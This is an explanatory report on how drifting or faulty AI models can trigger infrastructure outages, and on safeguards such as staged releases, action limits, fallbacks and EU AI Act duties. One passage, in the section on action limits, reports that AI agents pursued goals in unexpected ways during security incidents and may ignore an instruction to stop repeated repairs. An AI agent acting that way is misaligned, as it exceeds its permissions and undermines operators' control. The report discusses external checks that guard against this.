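A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 led to speculation about AI. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives the causes the organisations reported, and none of them is model drift. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had stopped departures nationwide, blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. The flood came from only two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*.

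Microsoft's email outage that month shows how far an ordinary fault can spread. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the shared configuration of its email gateway servers. The defect took effect when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a system meant to contain the damage also failed. A drifting model could start a similar cascade by wrongly draining servers, which would reduce capacity, but there is no sign that one did so here.

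Warnings about drift rest mostly on argument rather than documented incidents. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* warns that "silent drift" could help small anomalies grow into regional disruptions, but cites no case where this happened. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that an AI failure could cascade because electricity, communications and other infrastructure depend on each other. It also notes that automation can prevent cascades when people are too slow to act, for example by balancing a power grid within milliseconds.

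The lack of cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Drift usually reduces accuracy gradually, so it is more likely to cause needless drains and missed attacks than a sudden outage. Outage reports also tend to focus on the trigger, and may not mention that a less accurate model had already used up some spare capacity.

The lockdowns of 2020 came closer to causing a shared failure because they changed electricity use across whole countries at once. Forecasting models trained on earlier years could all go wrong together, even if different companies had built them from different data. The experts who corrected the French forecasts by hand could act as an independent check because they knew about the lockdown, information the models lacked.

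## Staged releases, limits on actions and fallback systems

In 2020, French experts could correct a bad electricity forecast by hand. But a program that drains servers or blocks traffic often acts before anyone has checked its decision, so its operator has to decide in advance how quickly to roll out a new model and what takes over if it fails.

### From stored data to full control

The company with 10,000 servers could start by testing each new model on data from after its training period, such as July's records if the training data ends in June. Engineers would test the old model on the same data for comparison. Randomly held-out records from the training months would be an easier test, because the model would have trained on data from the same servers on neighbouring days and could score well by recognising individual machines.

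Tests on stored data cannot reveal a fault in the live pipeline, such as a feature that the live program rescales differently. The new model therefore runs in shadow mode for a week, scoring all 10,000 live servers while only the old model's flags take servers out of service. If the new model flags 515 servers a day and the old one flags 66, engineers can find out why before the new model takes any server out of service.

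Shadow mode is less useful for measuring accuracy. About 140 servers would fail that week, but the old model's drains prevent 112 of the crashes. Engineers see only the other 28, which the old model missed. A new model could do well on those 28 and still miss failures that the old one catches. The random sample of flagged servers left in service, described earlier, would reveal some of those missed failures.

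Shadow mode also leaves out the effects of the model's own actions, such as extra heat in the servers that take over a drained server's work. So the company next gives the new model control of 1% of its servers, or 100. These should come from every hall and include every type of hardware, or the test might not reveal that the model misreads data from the newest servers.

A sound model flags 0.66 of these 100 servers a day on average. The company could decide beforehand to restore the old model if the new one raises five flags in one day. A sound model would reach five by chance about once in 1,650 days. A model as poor as the one after the fan update would flag about 5.15 servers a day and would have a 93% chance of triggering the rule within three days. The group is too small to show whether a model misses failures, since only one server in it fails every five days.

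A program should switch back to the old model automatically. It needs a stored copy of that model and input tables in the format the model expects. Switching back does not return drained servers to use, and it helps only if the new model caused the problem. If a data collection program began reporting temperatures in Fahrenheit on the day of the release, the old model would receive the same wrong values.

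### What a 15-minute delay would have cost Cloudflare

Cloudflare already released its software in stages before the outage of November 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team defines a release plan, the measurements that indicate success or failure, and the steps to take if something goes wrong. New software first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones. If a stage fails, the system restores the previous version.

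Configuration changes and data files did not go through this process. A system called Quicksilver sent them to 90% of servers within seconds, which let Cloudflare respond quickly to attackers. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bot-scoring outage, the company rushed out a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a framework for building websites. The change caused a failure that affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

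The timings of Cloudflare's November outage allow a rough estimate of what a delay would have achieved. If each new feature file had run on 1% of machines for 15 minutes before going to the rest, three files would have been on trial at any time, each on its own 1%, because Cloudflare made a new file every five minutes. Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the errors. Using the earlier time, the first bad file would have been due for full release at 11:35. An automated test detected the fault at 11:31.

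At worst, the files from 11:20, 11:25 and 11:30 would all have been bad, and each would have made a different 1% of machines fail, for 11, 6 and 1 minutes respectively. This is equivalent to the whole network failing for about 11 seconds. The real failure lasted 190 minutes, though the network recovered at times early on. In exchange, most machines would always have used bot data 15 to 20 minutes old, instead of at most five.

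The estimate assumes that the test would have detected the errors just as quickly with only a few machines failing. A test of the whole network's error rate might not have, so engineers need to compare the trial machines with the others. The necessary length of the trial also depends on when the errors began. If they began at 11:20, a ten-minute trial would have ended one minute before the test detected them, but if they began at 11:28, five minutes would have been enough.

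Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm slightly older data does. Suppose bot operators introduce ten new tactics a day and each works for an extra 15 minutes because of the delay, for a total of 150 minutes a day. One 190-minute outage in six years averages about five seconds a day. The delay is then worthwhile only if a minute of outage does at least 1,700 times as much harm as a minute in which one new tactic goes unnoticed. This is plausible for Cloudflare, because an outage stops most of its traffic while a single tactic may affect only a few sites. It might not be true of a company that distributes warnings about attacks in progress.

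The database change that triggered the November outage was rolled out gradually, but the fault still spread because the resulting feature files went everywhere at once.

### What Cloudflare has changed

In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and data files, releases them gradually, monitors the results and rolls back any release that causes problems. Teams can add any new type of file to it when they discover a risk.

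Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs, has one copy that serves only free customers and receives each change first. In one week, the company started more than 50 such releases, which often overlapped. A later release may already be under way when engineers find a fault in an earlier one, so they need records of which version each group was using.

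Releasing a file to free customers first protects paying customers, but it can hide some faults. For example, if few free customers have rules that use bot scores, a file that sets every score to zero could pass the trial because traffic in the trial would look normal.

Cloudflare says the new process would have caught the bot-scoring fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. That is likely for a crash, which monitoring can detect within minutes. The company does not report how often Snapstone has reversed a release, or how many of those reversals were false alarms. It says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer go out instantly, so some still do.

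### Limits on how much a system may change

A model that passes every release check can still receive bad inputs a month later. A limit on its actions contains the damage even if no one knows what went wrong. The server company drains 66 servers a day, or 2.75 an hour. If the company sets the limit at ten an hour and flags arrive independently, a sound model will exceed it about once a year. A model that suddenly flags every server can drain only ten before the program stops and calls an engineer.

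The hourly limit is less effective against smaller faults. If the number of flags doubles to 132 a day, the model would exceed ten an hour only about once in 40 hours, but it would exceed a second limit of 100 a day almost every day. Both limits can block correct actions. After a cooling failure, 300 servers might really be at risk, and an engineer would have to raise both limits quickly.

Language-model agents also need a limit on repeated repair attempts. Hochstein expects agents to make some incidents worse with failed repairs, and points to a talk by OpenAI about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways that people would not have expected from a colleague. Telling an agent to stop after two failed repairs may therefore not be enough, because the agent may not obey. A separate program, like the one that checks AI Operator's plans at Google,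 can count the attempts and withdraw the agent's permission to make changes before engineers take over.

### Expiry times and independent measurements in SOL

Even a small number of actions can do harm if they rest on old or wrong data. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, developed safeguards for programs that learn on a cloud server while it runs customers' work. Such a program might adjust processor speed every second, too fast for a central system to help. SOL separates the part that learns from the part that acts, and protects them as follows:

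1. It checks every reading and discards impossible ones before the model can learn from them.
2. It gives each prediction an expiry time. If no valid prediction is available when an action is due, the acting part chooses a safe default.
3. It regularly checks the model's accuracy. While accuracy is poor, SOL replaces the predictions with cautious defaults but lets the model continue to learn, so that it can recover.
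4. It measures the effect on customers or the server separately from the model, and stops or reverses the program's actions if the effect is bad.
5. It has a clean-up command that returns the server to its normal state, which engineers can use without knowing how the program works.

The researchers deliberately introduced faults into a program that raises processor speed when this helps customers. The table shows the faults' effects with and without the relevant safeguard.

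| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| The model always chooses the highest speed | 268% more power used | 18% more power used |
| Predictions arrive 30 seconds late | 36% more power used | 3% more power used |

The workload behind the second result depended on the disk, so running the processor faster brought no benefit. All the tests ran on a single server, and the researchers knew which faults to expect. The impossible readings were also easy to recognise. In the six-day incident, the temperatures that were eight degrees too high would have passed a range check, so only an accuracy check or a separate measurement could have caught them.

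A second program lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work. When the customer is using all its cores, the program cannot measure how many more it would have used. A model that learns from those readings underestimates demand and lends out too many cores, which made the slowest responses up to 40% slower. When SOL discarded those readings, the slowdown stayed well below 10%. The drained servers pose a similar problem, because their true outcomes never reach the training data.

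The right expiry time depends on how quickly a late decision does harm. The program that adjusts processor speed waits up to five seconds for a prediction, because wasting power for a few seconds does little harm. The program that lends cores waits a tenth of a second, because a customer may need them back immediately. The server company could let a decision to drain a server expire after ten minutes and then score the server again. A similar check just before each change might have stopped the slow program at AWS from applying its outdated network plan.

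Wang and colleagues also tested whether a system needs to check both its model and the effects of its actions. A third program moves rarely used data to slower memory and is meant to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On workloads designed to be hard to predict, it met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With checks on effects alone, the program recovered quickly from brief mistakes but took several minutes to recover from a run of bad predictions. Checking the model's accuracy as well kept those predictions from causing the problem.

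### Google's controls for data-centre cooling

Google used similar protections on a physical system several years earlier. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, but operators found the recommendations took too much work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that changed the settings itself. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.

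The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits that the operators set. It then sent its choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own limits. If the AI system broke a safety limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch to conventional rules at any time, and the handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes in how the equipment ran.

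Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some possible savings. Even within these limits, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. These savings do not measure safety, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards intervened or what would have happened without them.

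The second check could reject a dangerous setting from the cloud even if the AI system had gone badly wrong, but it would miss a dangerous setting that looked safe because both systems were reading the same faulty thermometer.

### When to switch to a simpler system

A fallback is useful only if something triggers it in time. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) examines this problem in video streaming. A learned program called Pensieve chose the picture quality for each few seconds of video, and the fallback was a simple method based on the amount of video already downloaded. The researchers trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network data in turn, two from real mobile networks and four artificial.

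Pensieve beat the simple method whenever the training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 combinations where they came from different sets, it usually did worse than the simple method and sometimes worse than choosing at random. The researchers compared three warning signs for switching to the fallback:

- recent network speeds that are unlike the training data
- disagreement among five versions of Pensieve about what to do
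- disagreement among five estimates of how well the video will play from now on.

They adjusted all three to perform equally well in familiar conditions. All three did better there than the simple method but worse than Pensieve alone, because false alarms sometimes triggered the fallback.

In unfamiliar conditions, unusual network speeds were the safest warning sign, with the best average performance and the least bad worst case. Disagreement about how well the video would play gave the best results in favourable cases. Disagreement about what to do worked poorly, with average performance worse than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five versions had learned different but equally good strategies. They would then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the alarm had to be set to go off only when disagreement was high.

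The experiment used only one video, and the ranking may differ for other systems. A check on network speeds tests inputs, so it would not trigger the fallback after pure concept drift.

A fallback also affects what a model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) describes a streaming program that learns while people watch. At first, it has control only when the buffer holds plenty of downloaded video, so a mistake is unlikely to interrupt playback. A simple method handles the riskier moments, and the learning program gradually takes over more of them. But this gives it no practice with a nearly empty buffer. The researchers solved this by reporting a smaller buffer to the program than it really had. This works because a video buffer is easy to simulate, but it would be harder to give a model practice with a failing power grid.

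### Stopping, continuing unprotected or using the last good version

When an AI system is unavailable, the service that depends on it can stop (fail closed), continue without protection (fail open) or use the last good version (fail stale). The best choice depends on the service.

| Response | Bot scoring | Login checks | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Real visitors cannot reach the site | Nobody can log in, including intruders | Servers without a valid score go out of use, and capacity runs short |
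| Continue unprotected | Bots get in | Anyone can log in | Crashes rise from 4 to 20 a day |
| Use the last good version | Only new kinds of bot get in | People who have since lost their access may still get in | Crashes stay near 4 a day unless the servers have changed |

Cloudflare now uses the last good configuration where it can. If the bot-scoring system has none, it lets traffic through, since a website can usually tolerate some bots better than an outage. For other services, the company decides case by case. Its login service, Access, failed closed in November 2025, so people who tried to log in got an error page and could not reach the application, while those already logged in could continue. Failing open would have let strangers into customers' internal systems.

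A default value can determine whether a system fails open or closed, even if no one intended it to. When Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a score of zero, sites that blocked low scores in effect failed closed. A default of 99 would have made them fail open. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare concluded that the proxy should have let traffic pass with an acceptable score.

Returning to the last good version is often the best of the three responses, but someone has to know which version was good. In the six-day incident, a program that kept the latest file to load without an error would have chosen faulty data, because the wrong temperatures loaded normally. A version may also have been good only for conditions that no longer exist. If engineers restored the model from before the fan update but not the earlier firmware, the model would again flag 515 servers a day. Old versions therefore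 need an expiry time too, after which a fixed rule or a person takes over.

Engineers also have to be able to reach the fallback. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems blocked staff from some of the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. A drill can expose a shared cause of failure, such as a backup that needs the same login service as the system it replaces.

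### Human intervention in industrial plants

Stopping equipment can itself be dangerous. If a drainage pump stops, a tunnel may flood. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning from AI to conventional systems, for instance when the AI system's performance or safety is too poor. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control.

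The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, because safe conditions differ between industries. A water utility might let a model adjust pump speeds as long as a separate gauge shows pressure within 5% of the target. If the pressure stayed outside that range for two minutes, the old controller would take over and an alarm would alert an operator. The utility would have to base the two-minute limit on how quickly the wrong pressure could damage a pipe.

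The agencies advise keeping people involved in important decisions and limiting how much AI systems can directly control equipment without a person. They suggest requiring human intervention when an AI system that changes control logic crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives a conflicting reading or when the plant changes state. They urge caution because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Plants should also add AI failures to their emergency plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system.

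More human involvement is not always safer. An operator who must approve hundreds of routine changes a day may stop examining them. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they advise plants to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems. In the server example, where 76% of flags are false alarms, an operator who rejected every flag would be right most of the time but prevent no crashes.

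Manual control also requires skills that people lose without practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can leave staff unable to run equipment during a failure. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year and controls a process by hand for 1% of that time gets 18 hours of practice, probably little of it in difficult conditions. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration and their own senses. A plant could also schedule shifts without AI, which would test the old controller as well as the staff.

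### Duties under the EU AI Act

The guidance is voluntary, while the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers and operators of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, the systems must also have measures against tampering with training data and pretrained components. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. It is less clear whether this last requirement covers a model that does not learn in use but is replaced every month with one trained on newer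 data. The drained servers show that such a model can have the same problem.

Other articles cover the origin and quality of training data, automatic logging, and designs that let people oversee and stop a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to provide competent human oversight, manage input data, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to trace a data fault, since a model can stay in use for longer. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers should also monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

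Many of the systems in the earlier examples would probably escape these duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of what counts as a safety component:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of network load |
| Adjustment of traffic lights | Analysis of traffic flow that triggers no changes |
| Water pressure sensing | Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines |
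| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Monitoring of a grid's networks for cyberattacks |

These examples suggest that a model that predicts server failures or scores bots would usually not be high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, also describes the category as narrow. The boundary can be hard to apply. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because the link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. Drift in such a forecast could therefore affect the grid even though the high-risk rules don't cover the system.

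The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.
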